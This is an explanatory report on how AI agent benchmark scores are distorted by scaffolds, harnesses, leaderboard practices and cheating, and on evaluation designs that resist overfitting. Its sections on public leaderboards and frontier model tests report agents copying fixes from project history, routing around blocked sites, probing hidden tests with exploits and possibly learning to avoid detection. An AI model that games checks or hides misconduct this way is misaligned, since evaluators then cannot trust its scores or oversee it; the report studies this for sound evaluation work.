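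The losses varied widely. GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32% on τ²-bench but stayed at 64% on a set of mathematical reasoning tasks. Some models improved at search, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 16% to 23% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Li and colleagues found that models had used tools from other domains. In one example, an agent looking for details about an AI model queried a model-hosting site's database directly, while the agent with only search tools had found only superficial information on the web.

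In General AgentBench, each model keeps its basic set-up and only the surroundings change, so the benchmark doesn't compare a general scaffold with a specialized one. The measured drop is partly due to the decision to show the model everything at once. It matters for any assistant that carries all its tools into every task, but a developer could add a step that first picks out the relevant tools, which might recover some of the loss.

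### What a specialized scaffold adds

When a specialized agent beats a general one that uses the same model, it may have had better information about the task, or it may have used the same information better. Sergey Rodionov's *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tries to separate these explanations using ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The general agent, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, used the same code and prompts for these games as for labyrinths and Terminal-Bench. Rodionov compared it with a scaffold he had written earlier for ARC-AGI-3.

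The specialized scaffold contains no extra rules or solutions. It sorts observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and restarts the game automatically after a loss. Rodionov also tested a version of the general agent with only the automatic restart added. The score combines the levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs, up to a maximum of 100:

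| Model and reasoning effort | General | General with automatic restart | Specialized | Specialized agent's cost relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 1.5 times |

The specialized agent leads by 7 to 19 points, and having a program handle the restart after a loss closes 34% to 60% of the gap. The general agent already had instructions to restart after a loss, so at least part of the specialized agent's advantage came from following a known rule more reliably.

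The gap in points between the specialized scaffold and the general agent shrinks as models improve, but the scores are also approaching the maximum of 100. As a share of the points that the general agent missed, the specialized scaffold's gain grows from 28% with the weakest set-up to 76% with the strongest. The shrinking gap therefore may not mean that better models will soon make specialized scaffolds unnecessary.

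The specialized agent also spent more in every row, and Rodionov can't say how much of its lead came from better organization and how much from extra computation. The test used ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, so developers could have adapted their scaffolds to them. Testing the agents on new games would show whether the lead holds.

Work on one benchmark can also produce a general improvement. While experimenting with ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov instructed the general agent to stop and report when it was unsure how to proceed. When it did, a program simply told it to continue. This raised the agent's score in seven of eight comparisons on the labyrinths, and he had not used the labyrinth results to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

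### General agents that use specialized models

A general agent can also hand part of the work to a specialized system. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so when appropriate. They put a coding agent in an isolated environment that contained several published scientific models, each with a short description. The agent had to choose a suitable model, if any, and write the code to run it.

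On three of the four tasks, the specialized model was far better than the agent's language model. The fourth was an astronomy quiz on which the language model alone scored 96.7% and the specialized model, AstroSage, scored only 67.1%. Because agents still used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, they averaged 68.5%, about 28 points below the language model alone.

Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume specialized models are better, or may not explore enough to find out whether they are. The set-up may also have encouraged the mistake, since an agent that finds a folder of scientific models might reasonably infer that it is supposed to use one. The same agents might rely on AstroSage less if it were one of a thousand programs on an ordinary computer.

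On the other three tasks, the evaluators' instructions had a larger effect than model size or the time limit. The instructions ranged from the bare task description to a complete recipe for running the right specialized model. For the models in the main experiment, the person who writes the adapter and its instructions could therefore change a general agent's score more than switching to a larger model would. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and the instructions mattered less.

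Results also depend on how evaluators count unfinished runs. On a task about the structure of RNA molecules, agents submitted an answer in only 61.7% of runs. Those answers scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.74 for the specialized model used correctly. Wiedmann and colleagues gave unfinished runs no score, and counting them as zeros would lower the agents' average to 0.39. Leaving out unfinished runs can make an agent look better than it is, whereas HAL had made its general agent look worse than it was by storing ungraded episodes as failures.

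### Unequal running conditions

Factors unrelated to an agent's generality can produce gaps as large as those in most of these comparisons. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. These are the largest differences it found, so they don't conflict with the smaller typical effects that Liu and Han measured.

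The best scaffold can also depend on the model. On a web benchmark in HAL, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, though both scaffolds are specialized for the web. An evaluator who compares a general and a specialized scaffold using only one model may therefore be measuring how well each scaffold suits that model.

The interface used to connect to a model can also affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on Epoch's analysis, reports that the AI company MiniMax found a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface to its model and standard ones. A general scaffold that supports many providers through one standard interface could lose points this way without any fault in its design.

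Hardware has a smaller effect, but it can still change a ranking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up can move scores on coding benchmarks by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set limits on time, processors and memory in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for limits that would not affect the results.

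Equal budgets don't make a comparison fully fair, because the same budget can be close to ideal for one agent and badly chosen for another. Li and colleagues made agents keep working until they had used a fixed number of tokens, and then raised that number. Accuracy usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell, and the turning point varied with the model and the type of task. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment, more time improved the scores of the largest model but lowered the average score of completed runs for the two smaller ones. A fair comparison would therefore test both agents at several budgets.

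### How much of the price is real

HAL's 13-point airline gap was almost entirely a product of the test. The same isn't necessarily true of every other gap, but this kind of error is more likely to hurt general agents. Developers of a specialized scaffold usually build it around the benchmark's conventions and notice when an episode doesn't end properly. A general agent often connects to the benchmark through an adapter, and when that connection fails, it usually scores zero. For this reason, published gaps probably overstate how much performance an agent loses by being general, unless the general agent also had a better model, as it did on AstaBench.

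Being general seems to have made the agent worse at ARC-AGI-3. It had the same model and the same information about the games as the specialized agent, but played them less well in all four set-ups. However, the specialized agent also used more computation. Specialized systems also cost more per task on the other benchmarks, about eleven times as much on AstaBench and about seven times as much on SWE-bench. Lower spending may therefore explain some of the general agents' apparent disadvantage. We don't know how much, because none of these comparisons gave both agents the same budget.

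For coding and customer service, the evidence doesn't support a large, fixed penalty for using a general agent. The strongest counterevidence is from HAL, where SWE-agent beat a general scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons, but this shows only that one particular general scaffold was worse at fixing bugs. In unfamiliar games, specialized procedures can still add 7 to 19 points. A developer could recover a third or more of that by adding one automatic rule to the general agent, though each such rule makes the agent a little less general.

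## What happened on public leaderboards and in frontier model tests

Unlike the researchers who compared scaffolds, a company with a new model has a lot at stake in the results. Since 2025, several cases have come to light in which a score greatly overstated the ability it was supposed to measure. These cases prove that gaming happens but can't show how often, because people usually investigate only when a score looks implausible. A trick that added two points might never be noticed. Developers were responsible in some of the cases, and in others the agent found a way around the task that its developers didn't want.

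### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard with no task list to memorize. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the more helpful answer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the standard formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

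1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release, then withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone. A competitor that submitted only one model would not get this advantage.

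New votes on the chosen version would gradually remove the bonus. The company would still benefit from what it had learned about visitors' tastes, because a version picked to please Arena visitors would continue to please them. Testing several versions is reasonable, since a company has to decide which one to release. The comparison becomes unfair when only some companies can test several versions and readers see only the winning score.

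Readers also need to know whether the model on the leaderboard is the one they can use. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, later said the company had fudged the results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that proprietary providers had access to more of the site's data than open-source ones did. It found that even a limited amount of extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena requests, by up to 112% in relative terms. The paper interprets this as overfitting to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality.

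A test where the public can ask anything covers a wider range of requests than almost any other. But as with GAIA, every answer is graded the same way, so a habit that wins votes on poems may also win them on code. It is hard to say when this becomes gaming, because satisfying people's preferences is part of what a chatbot company is trying to do.

### Answers in the project history

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model being trained by Poolside, a company that makes coding models, jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so reaching 64% without gaming the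 benchmark could have meant solving about nine in ten of the sound ones.

Each task starts with a copy of a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a problem. The copy's version history still included later changes, among them the fix. In one run, the agent searched the history for a term from the task, found the fix and displayed it in full. The grader only tests the final code, so a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so it can teach a model to copy.

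Someone had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before. After Adams and colleagues removed the later history, the agents tried to download the projects from GitHub, where the fixes are public. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site, though not every attempt worked.

The team couldn't cut off the internet, because many tasks need it to download files or install software. Programmers also have good reasons to look things up. On a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about rendering images, an agent found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. They are more critical of a run on the same benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to work out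 a player's moves from a video of the game Zork and searched a speedrunning website for the route.

Unclear rules may explain some of this behaviour, but they can't explain all of it. When the team added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the project, a version of the model especially prone to cheating did so less often but didn't stop.

### An 11-hour agent or a 270-hour agent

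Cheating can distort other measures much more than it distorts a percentage. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the agent's running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding where the curve crosses 50%.

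A few long tasks can greatly change the estimated task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. Its success rate then reaches 50% at about 10 hours. If there are ten 16-hour tasks and the agent passes three more of them by cheating, its pass rate on those tasks rises to 70% and the 50% point moves to about 91 hours. On a 200-task benchmark scored by the percentage of tasks passed, three extra passes would add 1.5 percentage points.

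METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that a task forbids. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

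| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest of the three estimates is close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

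Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the record rate may not be due to the model alone.

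### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 extends Chollet's ARC puzzles to interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, released it in March 2026. Its 135 turn-based games come with no instructions or stated goal. People solved all of them, while every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

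The score for each level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. Thinking between actions doesn't count against it.

For its main leaderboard, ARC Prize uses unpublished "semi-private" games. AI companies' servers receive these games during a test, under agreements not to keep the data, though ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. An experiment with Duke University showed why hidden games matter. With a scaffold hand-crafted for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are too few to estimate how much performance such scaffolds usually lose on new games, but the result is a clear example of a specialized scaffold failing to transfer.

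### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested models through its own minimal scaffold, which it now calls the Standard harness. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

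OpenAI turned on two features of its public interface. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Rodionov's general agent scored 91 on the same games with the same model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. The article also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. Chollet replied that general features available to every customer are acceptable, but scaffolds made for the benchmark are not. He conceded that different settings could create "a potential parity issue", which he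 could accept if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the results on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

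| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

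The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points under the Standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. This fits OpenAI's explanation that models had spent much of their effort repeatedly working out the same game, although scores with the adapter are so close to 100% that there is little room for differences. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so chance may have contributed to odd results such as the low score at low effort.

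ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies. It argues that a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under those conditions, where it must decide what to write down. On this reading, the missing 37 points reflect a real weakness in managing memory, which the adapter hides.

The case for the adapter is that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in its own products. Removing the adapter tests a configuration that those products don't use. The adapter also uses documented features and contains no knowledge of the games, which makes it very different from the hand-crafted scaffold in the Duke experiment. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 99.9% to gaming.

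Both figures can be correct because they support different claims. The 99.9% score is better evidence of how well Astra plays unfamiliar games in the kind of set-up OpenAI recommends. The right comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%. The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% to 7.8%, mixes scores from the two harnesses, and TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

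Even identical harnesses may not be fair to every company, since some models can lose more than others when the harness discards their reasoning. Testing each model with its own company's adapter would help show whether this is a problem. Other models can also gain a lot from a scaffold. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, though clearing every level doesn't necessarily mean a perfect efficiency score. Budgets may also have differed, since ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000 and all twelve Astra runs cost more.

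A company can also choose which of its own results to report. According to TNW, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the live version gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% matches the run at maximum effort, and 99.99% is close to the run at high effort, which scored highest of the six. The difference is trivial here, but on a less saturated benchmark, reporting the best of six runs could overstate the score by several points.

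Fortune found, as TNW also reports, that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, but one doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Two Stanford researchers called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changes could be innocent, because set-ups and grading often change in the last hours before a launch.

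### Do gains on unfamiliar games carry over?

Keeping games hidden doesn't prevent a company from training on similar ones. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

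Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the pattern can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. This check could miss practice on similar games, which would help with both sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, even though ARC Prize says the public games are harder. Familiarity with the public games could explain the difference, but so could chance.

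Astra's jump didn't appear everywhere either. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines varied tests, and on the version in use at launch, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis replaced that version the next day with one that had harder tasks and more private tasks, so the tie may partly reflect an outdated index. But it counts against treating a large gain on unfamiliar games as an equally large gain in general usefulness. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. These results are also only from September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Zvi published *AI #195*.

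### More tools, more ways to cheat

Broad tests weren't clearly harder to game in these cases. Companies could tune models to Chatbot Arena even though it takes requests on any subject, and agents searched for solutions to Terminal-Bench's varied tasks as well as SWE-Bench Pro's bug fixes. The agent's freedom of action seems to have mattered more. Poolside's agents had a command line and the internet. An ARC-AGI-3 player in the Standard harness can only make moves in a game and keep notes, because ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default. An evaluator can restrict a game-playing agent this way, but a general agent needs broad tools for much of its work, so a test without them would be harder to game but less relevant.

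More capable agents can also make better use of the same tools. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, ran several models with a standard harness and a strict one. It interprets the difference between the two scores as a sign of cheating:

| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual | Drop on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
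| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 7.5 points | 20.7 points |

Cursor concludes that newer and more sophisticated models cheat far more. If the strict harness also removed legitimate help, that could explain some of the drop in scores. GPT models didn't show the same increase in cheating and generally had smaller drops, so capability can't be the only factor.

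OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did. This is evidence that training can reduce such behaviour even as ability grows. However, going beyond the authorized target is only one way to break the rules, and OpenAI was testing its own product. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could also mean that a model had learned to avoid detection. METR's testers would then see no cheating attempts to mark as failures, and the time horizon would look more reliable than it was.

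## Evaluation designs that reduce gaming and overfitting

ARC Prize kept its test games secret, which stopped developers from writing solutions for them but didn't resolve which harness made for a fair comparison. Other designs also prevent only some causes of misleading scores, so evaluators have to combine several. Researchers who trained agents to play video games tried many of these designs before language-model agents existed, and some of the best measurements come from their work.

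### Holding back whole games

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) let AI agents play Atari 2600 games through a single interface. They wanted to test general methods, so they held back whole games, following the rule that more general agents should be tested on less familiar holdouts. Developers were supposed to tune their methods on five games and then test them on 50 others, ideally only once.

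The 50 games came from the 381 listed on Wikipedia. Of those, 123 had their own page, a single-player mode and a few other properties, and the 50 were drawn at random from these 123. Because the 50 are a random sample from a known list, the usual error margins apply to a claim about all 123 games. Few tests of general agents have such a list to draw from.

The split exposed at least one weak method, DISCO, which tries to detect objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on unseen ones. On two tuning games, Asterix and Seaquest, its scores were 88% and 63% of those of BASS, a method that records the colours in each part of the screen. On two unseen games, H.E.R.O. and Zaxxon, they were 42% and 3%. These are only four games, but a developer who saw only the first two would have badly overestimated DISCO.

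Bellemare and colleagues also ran very simple agents for comparison. In Tennis and two other games, an agent that did nothing outscored every learning method because it avoided losing points by not playing. The same check takes almost no effort and would have revealed τ-bench's problem with empty responses.

Five years later, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had applied the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, and others tuned them separately for each game. The paper still recommends the split. But every game was public, so the split depended on developers choosing not to tune on the test games, which is harder to expect from companies competing for first place.

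### Memorized moves

An Atari game always starts in the same state, and the same moves lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries something else.

They then changed the protocol slightly. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They call these "sticky actions". The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen:

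| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored twice as high as DQN in the original version but far lower than DQN in the new one. DQN's scores hardly changed, so the games had not simply become harder. The new version used the same games and needed only a small addition to the code.

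The type of randomness matters. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well when each game starts from a random position, because everything after the start remains predictable. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that common ways of adding randomness don't necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could perform drastically differently on new tests. Sticky actions disrupt memorized sequences, but the agent still plays the same levels it practised on.

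### Drawing the environment from a distribution

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) proposed testing agents in environments that the evaluator draws at random. One example is a simulated helicopter that has to hover in place. A developer can find the right control settings for a fixed wind by trial and error and build them in, so the evaluator draws a new wind for every trial, and the agent has to work out the wind for itself.

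Suppose there are three equally likely winds. A helicopter with fixed settings scores 100 in the wind its developer tuned it for and 10 in the other two, while an adaptive one scores 80 in all three. On a test with only the familiar wind, the fixed helicopter wins 100 to 80. If the wind is drawn at random for each test, the fixed helicopter averages 40 and the adaptive one still averages 80. More tuning to one wind can't close that gap, because the developer doesn't know which wind will be drawn.

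Whiteson and colleagues define the test as a pair, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is the set of possible environments and μ gives the probability of each. An evaluator who writes down G has to state which environments a claim about an agent covers and how much each one counts. This also distinguishes fitting from overfitting. If the claim excludes hurricanes, for example, an agent that fails in them but handles every wind the claim covers is well fitted. An agent is overfitted if it does well in the test winds at the expense of other winds the claim covers.

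They describe three ways to run such a test:

- In the open version, developers know G and can practise on as many draws as they like. They can't prepare for one particular draw, but if G misrepresents real winds, they may prepare for the wrong range.
- In the secret version, developers get a fixed set of practice environments and never see G. This also protects against preparing for the wrong range, but it requires a trusted third party.
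- In the "meta" version, the evaluator first draws a distribution (a climate, say) and then draws several environments from it. Nothing has to stay secret, but the number of trials may be prohibitive.

Whiteson and colleagues ran their own experiment on three standard control problems, including one in which a car has to get up a hill. Each environment changed the scale and form of the sensor readings. One learning method worked out the range of the readings as it went along, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third had the correct range in advance. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 environments and tested the best on 100 others.

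The adaptive method did significantly better than the fixed range on all three problems and roughly matched the method that was given the right range. It would have had no advantage in a single environment, because a developer could find the right range by experimenting. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the distribution to favour adaptation. Their result therefore shows that testing on randomly drawn environments can reveal an ability that a fixed test would miss, but not how much of existing scores is due to overfitting.

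### How many levels an agent needs

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduces Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program creates the levels, varying the layout, the artwork and where and when objects appear. Agents train on a limited set of levels and are tested on levels they have not seen.

Cobbe and colleagues tested how many training levels are enough by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps in total. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores required up to 10,000 levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had reported a similar result for CoinRun, a generated game that later became part of Procgen. Agents there needed far more training environments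 than earlier research had used.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend training agents on 500 levels per game, or 200 in an easier version. Agents begin to generalize at around 500 levels, so the benchmark can distinguish better methods from worse ones. They still found a lot of overfitting in most games with 500 levels. In some games, the gap between training and test scores was small only because agents played badly on both sets of levels, so evaluators should report both scores, not just the difference.

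In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on easier levels in a fixed order, much as researchers usually train agents on Atari games. The agents started again from the first level whenever they failed, and rarely got past the twentieth. They became competent on those early levels but learned almost nothing about the game in general, as Cobbe and colleagues found when they shuffled the order.

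The full protocol takes about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor, or 384 hours for all 16 games. The easier version takes about three hours per game. Creating new levels takes almost no effort once the program exists, but someone has to write a program that makes solvable levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of their levels are solvable. A generator of customer-service requests would also have to work out the right answer to each request, which is much harder when a policy is ambiguous.

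The figure of 500 levels doesn't apply to language-model agents. Procgen agents start with no knowledge of the game, so an evaluator can limit how much they practice. The developer of a language-model agent can use a public generator to make unlimited practice tasks. Testing on newly generated tasks therefore prevents agents from reusing memorized answers, but some agents can still have had more practice than others.

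Procgen holds out levels rather than whole games. Success on new levels of one game is weak evidence that an agent could play another, which the Atari split was meant to test. Evaluating a general agent requires holding out both levels and games.

### Secret tasks and new tasks

When nobody can write a program to generate tasks, evaluators can keep hand-written tasks secret. Kapoor and colleagues recommend keeping even changes to a website secret, because developers could otherwise adapt to those particular changes. Evaluators also need to limit submissions or feedback. Kaggle's hidden tests and one-bit feedback both worked well with thousands of test items, but nobody has shown that either works as well with a few hundred agent tasks.

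Whiteson and colleagues considered secret tests feasible for competitions, where one group can keep the test material hidden for a short time. They thought such tests would probably not work for comparing agents tested years apart, because the material would have to stay hidden for the whole period.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding and correcting a benchmark's mistakes, and a secret benchmark may contain just as many as a public one. Liu could find the grading error in HAL only because its maintainers had released their code and logs. People found the faulty tasks in τ-bench and SWE-bench by reading them.

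One compromise is to keep tasks secret while they are in use, then publish them with the logs. Outsiders can check the old round while agents take a new one. Replacing tasks regularly also limits contamination, but it doesn't stop shortcuts based on a format that all the rounds share.

Using new tasks in each round makes scores harder to compare across rounds. As with the new ImageNet tests, a falling score may just mean that the new round is harder. Running a few older agents on the new tasks would help to show whether it is. But if each round has 200 tasks and an older agent passes about half, luck alone gives the difference between its two scores a standard error of five percentage points. With 2,000 tasks per round, the standard error is 1.6 points. The older agents' models must also still be available and unchanged.

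### Equal conditions, or each agent as built

A test of general and specialized agents needs an interface that both can use. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues require only that a scaffold provide one function that takes a task and returns the responses. They report that this cut the time needed to set up a benchmark from weeks to hours. It also made it possible to compare models on the same scaffold, which had rarely been done. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the chosen models with the same scaffold.

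However, a common interface can't guarantee equal treatment, as HAL's ungraded airline episodes showed. Evaluators also need to check that agents are running the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that resellers may serve compressed versions under the original name.

Evaluators also have to decide how much to equalize the agents' setups. Giving both agents the same model, budget and memory settings helps show which scaffold is better, but a company choosing a product needs to know how each one performs as its developer ships it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between evaluating models for scientific purposes and evaluating systems for a purchase.

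A benchmark can test two systems under equal conditions and still mislead buyers if those conditions differ from real use. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, a system answers all the questions about a book at once. Under that rule, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as feeding the whole novel to the model. Real users tend to ask one question at a time, and looking up passages then costs less than a twentieth as much, with similar accuracy. It is often worth running both an equalized test and one with each agent as built, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, and labelling the results clearly.

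Changing the protocol can show whether an agent's score depends on the benchmark's format. In the CHASE experiments, Zhu and colleagues stored each confirmed change as a program that anyone can apply to the same tasks. A maintainer could add the new scores to the leaderboard in a column beside the original scores. Each column requires another full round of runs. The evidence that these changes detect shortcuts is much stronger for the artificial ledger tasks than for real software.

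### Reading the logs and checking the grader

A score can't show how an agent got its result. HAL's 21,730 runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs, too many for people to read, so Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help search the logs of four benchmarks. They found copied answers, leaked test tasks, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Using the wrong card might look like any other failed task on a leaderboard, but a company would consider it much worse than a refusal.

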